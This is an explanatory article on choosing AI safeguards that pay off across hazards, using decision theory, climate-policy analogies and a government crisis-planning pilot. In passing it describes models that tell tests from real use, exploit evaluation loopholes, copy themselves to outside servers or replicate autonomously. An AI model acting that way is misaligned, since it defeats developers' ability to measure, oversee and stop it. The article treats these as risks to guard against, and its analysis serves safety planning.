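# No-regret AI safeguards: which protections pay off whichever dangerous capability appears

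## What a no-regret safeguard is, and why AI raises the question

A no-regret safeguard is a protective measure that is worth adopting even if the danger that prompted it never appears. The phrase comes from climate policy, where it described steps, such as saving energy, that would pay for themselves even if the climate stayed stable. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it, along with the looser term "low-regret", for measures that developers and governments could start while the risks are still disputed.

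Unlike the designers of a chlorine plant, who know what could leak, the developers of a general-purpose AI model do not know which dangerous ability it or its successor will acquire first. Such a model is a single system that writes software, answers scientific questions and carries out tasks on a computer. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures that lower the chance or size of a severe harm. They take time and money to build, and some help against only one kind of harm, so someone has to choose among them before knowing which dangerous abilities will appear.

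### The hazards developers track

Since September 2023, AI companies have published policies that set out which severe risks they test their models for and how they will respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of what the companies track falls under five hazards, or kinds of severe harm that an AI capability could cause or enable.

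Biological and chemical weapons appear most often, in eleven of the twelve policies as of December 2025, many of which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The fear is that a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known agent, or help an expert design a new one. Cyberattacks appear nearly as often. The concern is that a model could automate or strengthen attacks on computer systems, including those that run essential services.

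Six policies covered automated AI research, in which models do the work of expert AI researchers. Faster research harms nobody directly, but it could bring the other dangerous capabilities with less warning.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Companies cover it under different names. Magic, a developer of coding models, lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. Google DeepMind lists misalignment, which covers models with aims their developers did not intend. Large-scale manipulation, such as interference in an election, appears on the fewest lists. In December 2025, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included it. OpenAI still listed persuasion in METR's March 2025 edition but had dropped it by December.

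The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, classes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The division matters for choosing safeguards because checking customers' identities may keep a weapon-maker out, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers.

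An incident could also cut across the listed hazards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, imagines two such cases. In one, a cyberattack compromises the biosafety procedures of research laboratories. In the other, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody can say how dangerous it is. The companies organise their policies by hazard, and Mengesha finds no explicit trigger in them for either case.

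### Weights, access and thresholds

A developer's options for dealing with any of these hazards depend on who holds the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can read requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The developer has none of these powers over downloaded copies and cannot recall them.

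A misuse classifier is an automated system that reads requests, outputs or a model's internal signals and flags or blocks harmful use. It works only while whoever hosts the model wants the classifier there.

Developers use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous capability, to decide when to strengthen such protections. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR compared, has two. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

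An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a specified safeguard applies once a model reaches a specified threshold. In December 2025, nine of the twelve policies used capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, though people disagree about how far the law should rely on if-then rules.

### Why developers cannot wait for the threshold

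An if-then commitment sets when a safeguard must be working, but not when work on it must start. A safeguard can take months or years to get working after the decision to build it, and a capability can appear between one model and the next.

AI capabilities can advance faster than safeguards can be built. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At that rate, a cyber safeguard that takes a year to build will face models whose capabilities have doubled more than twice since work on it began. The article also describes tools with an even longer lead time, which would let rival states verify what each other's AI chips are doing without exposing secrets. None of these tools is mature, and by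 some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them, so a government that discovered a need for them during a crisis would not get them in time.

Developers may also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Adding safeguards under such uncertainty is sensible, but only a company whose safeguards are nearly ready can do it.

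Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock open LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) with a similar choice between stifling a useful technology and risking disaster. They grant that some safety measures hinder innovation, but describe safety and innovation as only sometimes in tension.

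Better forecasts would ease the problem, but Mengesha doubts that policy can rely on them. When people disagree about the odds, a plan built on a forecast tends to end in gridlock, because the parties reject each other's assumptions, or in overconfidence, because events take another course. Two people who disagree about whether biological weapons or cyberattacks will come first can still agree on a no-regret measure, which helps either way. Developers have to put some safeguards ahead of others because they lack the money and staff to build everything at once.

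### What climate policy meant by "no regret"

The term comes from the debate over cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The 2001 glossary of Working Group III of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a no-regrets policy as one that would "generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". A cut in emissions qualifies if gains such as lower energy costs and cleaner local air at least equal its cost to society. The test is demanding because it excludes the benefit of avoided warming.

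The idea then moved to adaptation, the work of preparing for a changed climate. *Early Value-for-Money Adaptation* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), a report for Britain's aid ministry, shows why the idea appealed to planners. Climate models for Ethiopia disagreed even on whether rainfall in the north would rise or fall by the 2050s, so an official planning irrigation could not rely on a single forecast.

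The World Bank's *Identifying Appropriate Adaptation Measures to Climate Change* uses the idea to classify farming projects. Early warning systems for villages that already suffer floods and droughts are no-regret because they help with today's weather. Promoting drought-resistant crops is low-regret where forecasters expect more drought, because it will probably be worthwhile, with a small risk that drought declines instead. Large dams, sea walls and the resettlement of whole communities are high-regret because they are expensive and hard to undo; a large dam, for example, lasts 60 to 80 years.

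Two of the World Bank's observations apply to AI. First, planners can start work on a no-regret measure at once, because more information would not change the decision, but with a high-regret measure they have to ask whether to wait and learn more. Second, a measure's label can change as the facts become clearer, so an investment that looks risky today may be safe in ten years. Similarly, a costly defence against one AI-enabled weapon could be a poor investment before any model shows the relevant skill and an obviously good one afterwards.

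No-regret strategies are one of five ways to cope with an uncertain climate that the economist Stéphane Hallegatte set out in 2009 in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*. The others are choosing reversible and flexible options, buying safety margins, using "soft" measures such as institutions and long-term planning, and shortening the time horizon of decisions. Slides by Hallegatte (2010) give examples. Better building norms bring benefits even without climate change. Restrictive land-use plans are reversible, since a city can always permit building later but can hardly remove a suburb. Drainage works in Copenhagen illustrate the cheap safety margin. Apart from the building norms, these measures need not bring benefits in every future, but they limit the loss from a wrong guess. Much of the AI policy called "no-regret" is really of this kind.

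### Three meanings and a condition

People who call an AI safeguard "no-regret" may have any of three claims in mind.

In the strict sense used in the IPCC's definition, a no-regret safeguard is worth its cost even if no hazard ever appears. Its co-benefits, meaning its benefits apart from protection against the hazard that prompted it, must therefore justify the cost on their own. Tighter security around model weights, for example, also keeps trade secrets from competitors, but that alone may not justify the most expensive kinds of security.

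A safeguard is robust if it is worth its cost whichever of the hazards appears, provided that at least one does. This is a weaker claim than saying it is no-regret in the strict sense, but for AI it is often more useful. A team that stands ready for any AI emergency, for example, can be robust without being no-regret. It may be well worth its cost if a cyberattack or a biological attack happens, but largely a waste of salaries if neither does.

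"Low-regret" usually refers to low cost. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change*, for example, uses the term for options that cost so little that nobody will much mind if they prove unnecessary. But low cost alone is a poor reason to adopt a measure, because the measure might also achieve almost nothing.

Watkiss and colleagues found that specialists generally agree on what "no-regret" means but define "low-regret" in several conflicting ways. One definition covers measures that would be no-regret if not for some hidden cost, another covers low-cost measures with large benefits if the climate does change, and a third covers measures that are robust or flexible. Some studies rate options as low-regret that others rate as high-regret. The AI literature has the same ambiguity. One of the five criteria that Fist and colleagues set for a low-regret AI policy is that it should "impose low costs,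 or deliver clear benefits" even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This criterion combines two different tests, and a legislator would want to know whether a policy passes because it costs little or because it would be useful anyway.

The IPCC counted benefits to society as a whole, so a safeguard can qualify as no-regret even if it loses money for the company that builds it. Watkiss and colleagues offer several reasons why people have not already adopted no-regret options, including benefits that markets don't capture, other uses for the money or land, and lack of information. Mengesha sees a similar pattern in AI, where everyone benefits from preparedness but the burden falls on those who must slow down or pay for standby capacity. A safeguard that is no-regret for society may therefore still need to be required or subsidized.

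All three meanings need a further condition, that the safeguard must not make another hazard worse. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* defines an "adverse side-effect" as a harm that a measure with one aim does to another aim. The World Bank gives the example of a project that steers farmers towards a single valuable crop, which may raise yields and save water but leave uninsured farmers worse off than before when a harvest fails. AI safeguards can have similar side-effects. A store of flagged conversations about dangerous pathogens would be valuable to anyone who broke into it, and Fist and colleagues warn against new regulatory machinery that could concentrate power in a few companies.

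### A log and a filter

A developer with hosted access might build a system that logs how people use the model and passes suspicious cases to reviewers. It might also build a filter that blocks questions about one class of weapon, such as nerve agents.

If nerve agents are the first serious hazard, the filter is probably the better of the two, because it can block an answer before anyone reads it, while reviewers may not see the answer until afterwards. If the first hazard is cyberattack, the filter doesn't help, and it will already have refused some chemists' legitimate questions. The logging system's records, software and reviewers are still useful, although someone must train the reviewers to recognize an attack on a computer network. If no hazard appears, the logs still help the developer catch fraud and trace faults.

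So the log is plausibly robust, and its co-benefits may bring it closer to being no-regret in the strict sense. The filter is neither robust nor no-regret, though a cheap one could count as low-regret. The developer may still be right to use it, because a hazard may be so likely or so terrible that a safeguard against it alone is the best use of the money. The log also has gaps, since it records nothing once a thief has the weights or the developer has published them.

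Four general safeguards, meaning ones that reduce harm from several hazards, arguably most resemble the log. Weight security protects the model from theft, and so protects every other control that depends on the developer holding the only copy. Misuse monitoring combines the log itself with classifiers and staff who act on what it turns up. Staged access gives vetted users a model, or its riskier functions, before or instead of a general release, which allows time to find out what the model can do. Response teams deal with an incident once it has begun. Developers have adopted the four unevenly. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve policies and deployment safeguards in all twelve, but Mengesha finds that such policies concentrate on prevention and contain little about how companies and governments would act together after prevention fails.

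## The arithmetic of general and hazard-specific safeguards

A developer choosing between the log and the filter has to weigh how likely each hazard is, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage each safeguard would prevent. Economists combine such figures into an expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this test a safeguard is worth buying if

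p₁L₁s₁ + p₂L₂s₂ + … + pₙLₙsₙ + B > C

Here p is the probability that a hazard appears during the period the safeguard covers, L is the loss it would cause if nobody had prepared, and s is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents. B is the co-benefits and C is the cost. A hazard-specific safeguard has only one nonzero term in the sum, because its s is zero for every other hazard. A general safeguard usually has a smaller s for each hazard but has nonzero terms for several. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, analyze a policy that works against both nuclear and biological terrorism in much the same way. They add up the attacks of each kind that the policy would stop and treat the total as a single hazard.

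### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer faces three independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 100. A general safeguard costs 5 and cuts the loss from any of them by 25%. It prevents an expected loss of 3 × 0.1 × 100 × 0.25 = 7.5, for a net gain of 2.5. A specific safeguard costs 8 and cuts the loss from one hazard by 60%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 × 0.6 = 6, for a net loss of 2. The developer should buy the general safeguard and none of the specific ones, even though each specific safeguard is more than twice as effective against its own hazard.

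The general safeguard's advantage comes from covering several hazards. If it covered only one, it would be worthwhile only if that hazard's probability exceeded 0.2, compared with 0.13 for the specific safeguard. When it covers three, it is worthwhile once each has a probability of about 0.07.

Even so, the general safeguard will probably have no hazard to protect against, since the probability that none appears is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The safeguard is robust because it costs 5 and saves 25 whichever hazard appears, but it is no-regret in the strict sense only if its co-benefits are worth at least 5. If a developer's logs save that much in fraud and debugging, the safeguard is worth buying however likely the hazards are.

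Having one safeguard also lowers the value of the next. Once the general safeguard has cut a loss from 100 to 75, a specific one removes 60% of 75, which is 45 rather than 60, and its break-even probability rises from 0.13 to 0.18. At a probability of 0.15, each safeguard is worth buying on its own, but the specific ones are not worth adding once a developer has the general one. Anyone who assesses each safeguard as if it were the only one will tend to buy too many.

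### Choosing without probabilities

All of this depends on setting each probability at 0.1, and nobody knows the real values. Someone who assumed 0.05 would buy nothing on the list, and someone who assumed 0.2 would buy everything.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the outcome the best available choice would have produced. A developer following the rule works out the largest regret each option could bring, then picks the option with the smallest.

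The calculation assumes that at most one of the three hazards appears and that the developer can combine safeguards freely. If a hazard appears, the best purchase in hindsight is the general safeguard plus the matching specific one, which together cost 13 and leave a loss of 30, for a total of 43. If no hazard appears, the best choice in hindsight is to buy nothing. The table gives the combined cost of safeguards and losses for every possible purchase. It assumes that if a purchase leaves some hazards without a specific safeguard, any hazard that appears is one of those.

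| Purchase | Bill, no hazard | Bill, one hazard | Regret, no hazard | Regret, one hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| General only | 5 | 80 | 5 | 37 | 37 |
| One specific | 8 | 108 | 8 | 65 | 65 |
| Two specific | 16 | 116 | 16 | 73 | 73 |
| All three specific | 24 | 64 | 24 | 21 | **24** |
| General and one specific | 13 | 88 | 13 | 45 | 45 |
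| General and two specific | 21 | 96 | 21 | 53 | 53 |
| General and all three specific | 29 | 59 | 29 | 16 | 29 |

Savage's minimax regret rule selects the full set of specific safeguards, which the expected-value test rejected. With the original probabilities, that set has an expected cost of 36, compared with 27.5 for the general safeguard alone and 30 for doing nothing. The results differ because minimax regret gives no extra weight to the most likely outcome, in which nothing happens.

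The better choice also depends on the number of hazards. Covering every hazard separately costs another 8 for each one added, and the developer regrets the whole sum if none appears. The general safeguard's largest regret stays at 37 however many hazards there are. The specific set's largest regret is lower with four hazards, at 32, but rises to 40 with five, so the general safeguard is better from there on. If the general safeguard halved losses instead of cutting them by a quarter, its largest regret would fall to 22, the lowest of any purchase even with three hazards.

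That dependence on counting is a serious weakness. The companies in METR's comparison mostly track five hazards, which would put the general safeguard narrowly ahead. But if someone filed automated AI research under loss of control, there would be four, and the answer would flip even though the hazards themselves were the same. The rule is also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Buying the general safeguard and one specific one has a poor largest regret of 45, yet that pair sets the benchmark of 43 that makes the other options look bad. If the developer could not combine the two kinds, the general safeguard's regret would drop to 32 and it would tie with the specific set at four hazards. Minimax regret is probably more useful for identifying which gap would do the most harm than for setting a budget.

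### What waiting is worth

So far the developer has had to buy a safeguard now or never. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, helped to introduce a third option into cost-benefit analysis: delaying a decision that is hard to undo until more is known. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Someone who waits to find out can choose the better option in either case, which is no longer possible once the forest has been cleared.

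Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of waiting as a difference between two averages:

value of waiting = E[max(benefits of each choice)] − max(E[benefits of each choice])

E means the expected value. The first term is the decision-maker's average payoff from learning the facts before choosing, and the second is the average payoff from the best choice made without knowing them. The first can never be smaller than the second.

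In the worked example, buying the specific safeguard today loses 2 on average, so the developer's best choice without more information is not to buy it, which brings 0. If the developer instead waits for a reliable warning, such as a test in which a model shows the first signs of a dangerous skill, there is a 0.1 probability that the warning comes. The developer then pays 8 to avoid a loss of 60, gaining 52. If no warning comes, it spends nothing. Waiting therefore gains 5.2 on average, compared with 0 for never buying the safeguard.

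If warnings always came in time, it would also be better to build the general safeguard late. The developer would then build it only in the 27% of cases where some hazard appears, and the expected gain would rise from 2.5 to about 6.1. Being general is therefore not in itself a reason to build a safeguard early. This argument for waiting applies to every safeguard except one that is no-regret in the strict sense.

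Fisher notes that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. For safeguards, the learning must also come early enough to act on. If a filter takes a year to build and the warning comes six months before the first attack, the developer cannot finish the filter in time. If warnings always come too late, waiting is worth nothing. If they sometimes come in time, the developer has to compare waiting with buying now. When the hazard's probability is 0.2, buying the specific safeguard now gains 4 on average, while waiting gains 10.4 if the warning always comes in time. Waiting is therefore better only if the warning comes in time in more than about 38% of cases. For the general safeguard at the original probabilities, the threshold is about 41%.

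Shortening the lead time can be worth paying for in itself. Suppose the developer could spend 2 now on design and data, then finish the specific safeguard for another 6 within six months of a warning. The expected gain is 0.1 × (60 − 6) − 2 = 3.4, whereas buying the whole safeguard today loses money and waiting without preparing is useless.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled how construction time affects investment by a firm resembling an electric utility, which must add capacity to meet uncertain demand and pays for any shortage. When construction took one year, more uncertainty made the firm delay investment. When it took eight years, uncertainty hardly affected the timing and could even make the firm invest slightly earlier, in smaller plants. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*,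 likewise found that uncertainty discourages investment when lags are short, but a moderate amount encourages it when lags are long enough. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the utility expects demand to grow and will need the plant sooner or later, whereas a developer may never need a defence against one particular weapon. The comparison fits a general safeguard better, since developers are more likely to need some protection of that kind than any one filter.

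Harm may also accumulate during the wait. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but the climate cannot be restored either. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) therefore separates the value of learning, given that one has waited, from the net value of waiting, which is the value a developer needs.

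Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI counterpart to clearing the forest, and is just as hard to undo. Option value is therefore a clearer argument against releasing weights early than for delaying work on safeguards. Its size is uncertain. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a 2008 survey of only 158 people about the water in an Iowa lake, Corrigan and colleagues found that respondents would pay over 75% less for improvements if paying now meant giving up a year of learning.

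### Hazards that arrive together

The hazards in the worked example were independent, but a single advance in general reasoning might make a model better at biology and at hacking in the same month. This correlation does not change the general safeguard's expected value as long as the losses add up. If all three hazards arrive together with probability 0.1, or not at all, the safeguard still prevents a loss of 7.5 on average. The probability that it is not needed rises from 0.73 to 0.9, but when it is needed, the developer faces a loss of 300 at once.

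A safeguard with limited capacity may fail when several incidents happen at once. Log storage can expand quickly, but a response team that cuts the loss from one incident by 25% might cut it by only 10% for each of three simultaneous incidents. The team's expected benefit then falls to 3, below its cost of 5. Anyone weighing the cost of such a team should therefore estimate how well it would perform when most overloaded.

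The minimax result also changes if several hazards can occur together. If all three can, the general safeguard alone has a largest regret of 111, compared with 25 for the specific set, and adding more hazards to the list no longer helps it. Its advantage with five or more hazards holds only if at most one appears.

Martin and Pindyck show that adding up separate expected values can mislead in another way when catastrophes are very large. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless averted. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one, but only 60% to avert both, because each further cut in consumption hurts more. If each costs 35% to avert, averting either one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by averting only one. The ordinary test still works when projects are few and small relative to the economy.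 That covers most of what a developer might buy, but it might not cover a worldwide halt to training large models.

Policies that cover two catastrophes at once look especially attractive here. Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven real threats, using figures they regard as speculative. Under one assumption about risk aversion, society should avert nuclear terrorism but not bioterrorism, even though it would pay 7.9% of consumption to avert bioterrorism and doing so would cost only 3%. If one policy could avert both for the cost of one, society would not have to choose between them.

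### Safeguards that need each other

The combined effect of two safeguards depends on whether they form separate layers or a single barrier. *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, by Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, models protections as layers. An attacker has to breach every layer, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of breaching each one. The worked example used the same logic to multiply 75% by 40%, leaving 30% of the loss. The paper contrasts this with a model by Hausken in which general and special efforts feed into one joint barrier. Two teams reading the same queue of flagged conversations are closer to Hausken's model. The new team strengthens an existing barrier, so multiplying the two effects would overstate what it adds.

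Some safeguards are much less effective alone. If half the expected harm would come through stolen weights, a filter on the hosted model prevents 30% of the loss instead of 60%, and its break-even probability doubles from 0.13 to 0.27. Good weight security brings the filter's effect back to 60%. An analyst who credits the filter with the full 60%, and weight security only with the thefts it prevents directly, gives the filter credit that belongs to weight security. It is safer to cost and compare whole packages of safeguards.

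### Attackers who switch

The formula treats each hazard's probability as fixed, but people who want to cause harm can look for the least defended route. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides resources between two targets and an attacker who sees the division before choosing which to attack. The targets can be two cities, or two kinds of attack on the same city, such as nuclear and biological. Strengthening one makes an attack on the other more likely. A target can even be too secure, if protecting it diverts attackers to something the defender values more.

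In the worked example, suppose that all three hazards come from attackers willing to use any of the methods. A filter against one method appeared to prevent a loss of 6, but it prevents nothing if everyone it blocks moves to another method that causes the same loss. The general safeguard still prevents 7.5, because it leaves none of the three methods easier than the others. Real attackers are less flexible. A criminal group skilled in ransomware may lack both the desire and the equipment to make a pathogen, so the filter's true value lies between 0 and 6. Diverting attackers can also be useful if the remaining methods do much less damage.

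Bier finds that a central defender with very many similar targets should harden none of them, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. The defender should instead make attacks in general more difficult to mount, for instance through intelligence work that leads to arrests. Identity checks and account bans may do something similar for misuse of AI. But if a few targets are more likely to be attacked or more valuable than the rest, Bier advises concentrating on those, which gives even people who prefer general safeguards a fair reason to support a biological filter.

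*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who can spend on protection against terrorism, protection against natural disasters, or "all-hazards" protection that works against both, while a terrorist decides how hard to attack. When all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender relies on it alone. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever specialised protection is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying all-hazards protection once a unit of it costs more than one unit of each specialised kind combined.

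That last condition gives a quick check on any safeguard that people call general. In the worked example, the general safeguard takes 25 percentage points off three hazards at a cost of 5. If a developer could buy specific safeguards in small amounts at a proportional price, the same protection would cost 10. The general safeguard is therefore cheaper, but it would lose that advantage if its price doubled.

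Yolmeh and colleagues found that as the number of assets in each city grows, the best budget shifts from individual targets towards shared protection, then levels off. For AI, this suggests counting the routes to harm as well as the hazards, since there are many pathogens and far more programs with vulnerabilities. A modest change in the parameter for the cost-effectiveness of city-wide protection also altered how spending on it changed with the number of cities. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) includes a case study of important sites in Wisconsin, where the model's allocation was in some cases substantially better than the historical one. This kind of modelling can therefore be worthwhile when the inputs are decent, but nobody has comparable figures for AI safeguards yet.

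Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, point out that a hurricane does not respond to defences, whereas a terrorist may respond to stronger ones by giving up or by trying harder. They criticise the all-hazards approach in American emergency planning for leaving out this response. AI misuse is like terrorism in this respect. Loss of control is harder to classify. An ordinary malfunction, like a hurricane, does not respond to safeguards, but a model that can detect when it is being tested might find gaps in them much as an attacker would.

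When each target in Bier's model has its own owner, the owners together spend more on defence than a single defender would, because each gains by diverting attackers to a neighbour. An AI company whose model refuses a weapons question may likewise send the user to a rival's model or an open-weight one, and count the refusal as a success. Bier notes that owners instead spend too little in areas such as computer security, where one owner's precautions also keep viruses from spreading to others. Weight security probably has the same problem, because much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company.

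## Testing safeguards against many scenarios

The expected-value test needs probabilities that nobody has, and the results of minimax regret depend on how one counts the hazards. Another approach is to describe many possible futures, check how each option would do in each one, and keep the options that do acceptably in most. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed this idea into a method called robust decision making.

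### Robust decision making

The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even how their actions lead to results. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) puts AI in this category. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

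RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. The participants first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. A computer model then calculates how each option performs in many possible futures. Next, analysts search the results for clusters of futures in which an option fails, a step known as scenario discovery. Finally, the participants weigh the trade-offs and either choose an option, which may not be the best in any single future, or go back and design a better one.

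The general safeguard from the worked example cost 5 and prevented 25% of the loss from any of three hazards, each of which would cause a loss of 100. An analyst could test it in thousands of futures with different probabilities for each hazard. It would lose money in futures where the three probabilities add up to less than 0.2. Officials therefore need to agree only that the total is above 0.2, not on each probability.

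Lempert describes running a model thousands to millions of times, citing a regional transport plan for Sacramento as an example. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis, so planners have to write scenarios by hand. Lempert (2020) warns that scenarios chosen by experts can be biased, ambiguous or unconnected to the decision, and argues that the analysis should produce the scenarios rather than start from them.

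### Capability-based planning for AI crises

Defence and emergency planners have long used a simpler, related method called capability-based planning. They work out what an organisation must be able to do across a range of scenarios, instead of preparing for the most likely one. In this field, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as evacuate a city, not something an AI model can do.

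In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied capability-based planning to AI in a pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object that governments tend to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

The pilot covers four threat classes: loss of control, biological threats, cyber threats and power concentration, in which AI helps a small group gain or keep extraordinary control. To vary the scenarios, the team chose three questions per class, each with two possible answers.

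| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or diffuse? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI already begun improving itself recursively? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act alone or does a human approve? |
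| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Is access concentrated or diffuse? |
| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated or diffuse? | Does the AI act alone or does a human approve? |

Three such questions give eight combinations per class. The team looked for published scenarios to fit each combination and preferred the more severe ones where several fitted. This helps planners consider cases they might otherwise forget. The biological class, for example, must include an accident at an authorised laboratory as well as a terrorist attack. The four classes have 32 combinations in total, but the library has 28 scenarios by the paper's main count and 29 by another.

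The team described each government capability as a function paired with a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means containing a model that people are already using. The team listed 65 such pairs and rated 13.

### Scoring one capability

Raters judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria:

- **Applicable** (yes or no): the scenario creates a need for it. If not, the raters leave the other criteria blank.
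- **Effectiveness** (1 to 3): 1 means the outcome is no different from doing nothing, and 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis.
- **Necessary** (yes or no): it has no realistic substitute, so the response fails without it.
- **Externalities** (1 to 3): 1 means that using it costs only money and effort. A 3 means that it does harm lasting for years afterwards, or harms people who faced little of the risk.
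- **Deployable** (yes or no): a competent government could use it in time without having prepared.

The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which a capability is applicable, has effectiveness of at least 2 and has externalities of at most 2. The paper reports it as a share of all scenarios.

The example here is again "contain × deployment", this time an order to a company to cut users off from a model. The paper does not print a full set of ratings for any capability, so these scenarios and ratings are only illustrations. In the first scenario, a popular AI agent starts making payments that nobody authorised. The raters divide the crisis into points in time and look for the first one at which action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. If that point comes on the third day, when banks raise the alarm and the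 company can still switch the agent off, the raters judge the order as if the government gave it that day.

The order stops the payments, so its effectiveness score is 3. Nothing else would stop every copy of the agent at once, so the order is necessary. Businesses that rely on the agent lose it for a week, so the externalities score is 2. The government cannot legally give such an order unless it has prepared the power to do so, so the capability is not deployable.

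| Illustrative scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Necessary | Externalities | Deployable | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes unauthorised payments | Yes | 3 | Yes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Criminals use a hosted model against hospitals | Yes | 2 | No | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty model runs part of the power grid | Yes | 2 | No | 3 | No | No |
| Model has already copied itself to rented servers | Yes | 1 | No | 2 | No | No |
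| Terrorists design a pathogen with downloaded weights | No | – | – | – | – | No |

The capability counts in two of the five scenarios, so it scores 0.4. If only an effectiveness of 3 counted, it would score 0.2.

The score leaves out several things a buyer would want to know. Cutting off the model that runs the power grid would black out homes, but this lowers the score no more than the pathogen scenario, where the order is irrelevant. A capability could therefore rank first and still backfire badly in some crises, although Mengesha and colleagues describe their no-regret strategy as "never backfiring". The government's own spending does not affect the score either, because even an extremely expensive capability can have an externality rating of 1. Since every scenario contains a crisis, the score cannot show whether a capability is worth having if no crisis comes. It measures how widely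 a capability would help, which is part of robustness but well short of no-regret in the strict sense.

### What the pilot found

Institutional mobilisation (bringing the responsible public bodies into action) and international joint action did best under nearly every decision rule. Besides the no-regret rule, Mengesha and colleagues tried one that allowed no externalities above 1, one that counted only necessary capabilities, and one that counted only necessary capabilities in the worst scenarios. They conclude that if this pattern holds up, a government could start on these capabilities before agreeing on a strategy. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with laboratories and allies already exist. Both steps would cost little.

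The ranking changed when only decisive effects counted. Institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04, or one of the 28 scenarios. Containing a deployment rose to 0.32, or nine scenarios, which was the highest score under that rule. Institutional mobilisation would still help a little in almost every scenario.

The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them require an effectiveness of at least 2. A capability that passes one is therefore more likely to pass the rest. The only rule with a higher minimum ranked a different capability first.

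Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. The true number could be higher, since the team had not rated the other 52 capabilities. Biological scenarios needed few. Acquiring capabilities in order of rank is therefore risky. A government with only the two highest-scoring capabilities, mobilisation and joint action, would still fail in a loss-of-control crisis that required 12. The raters also assumed that whatever had to follow each capability was already in place, so a high score is weak evidence of a capability's value on its own.

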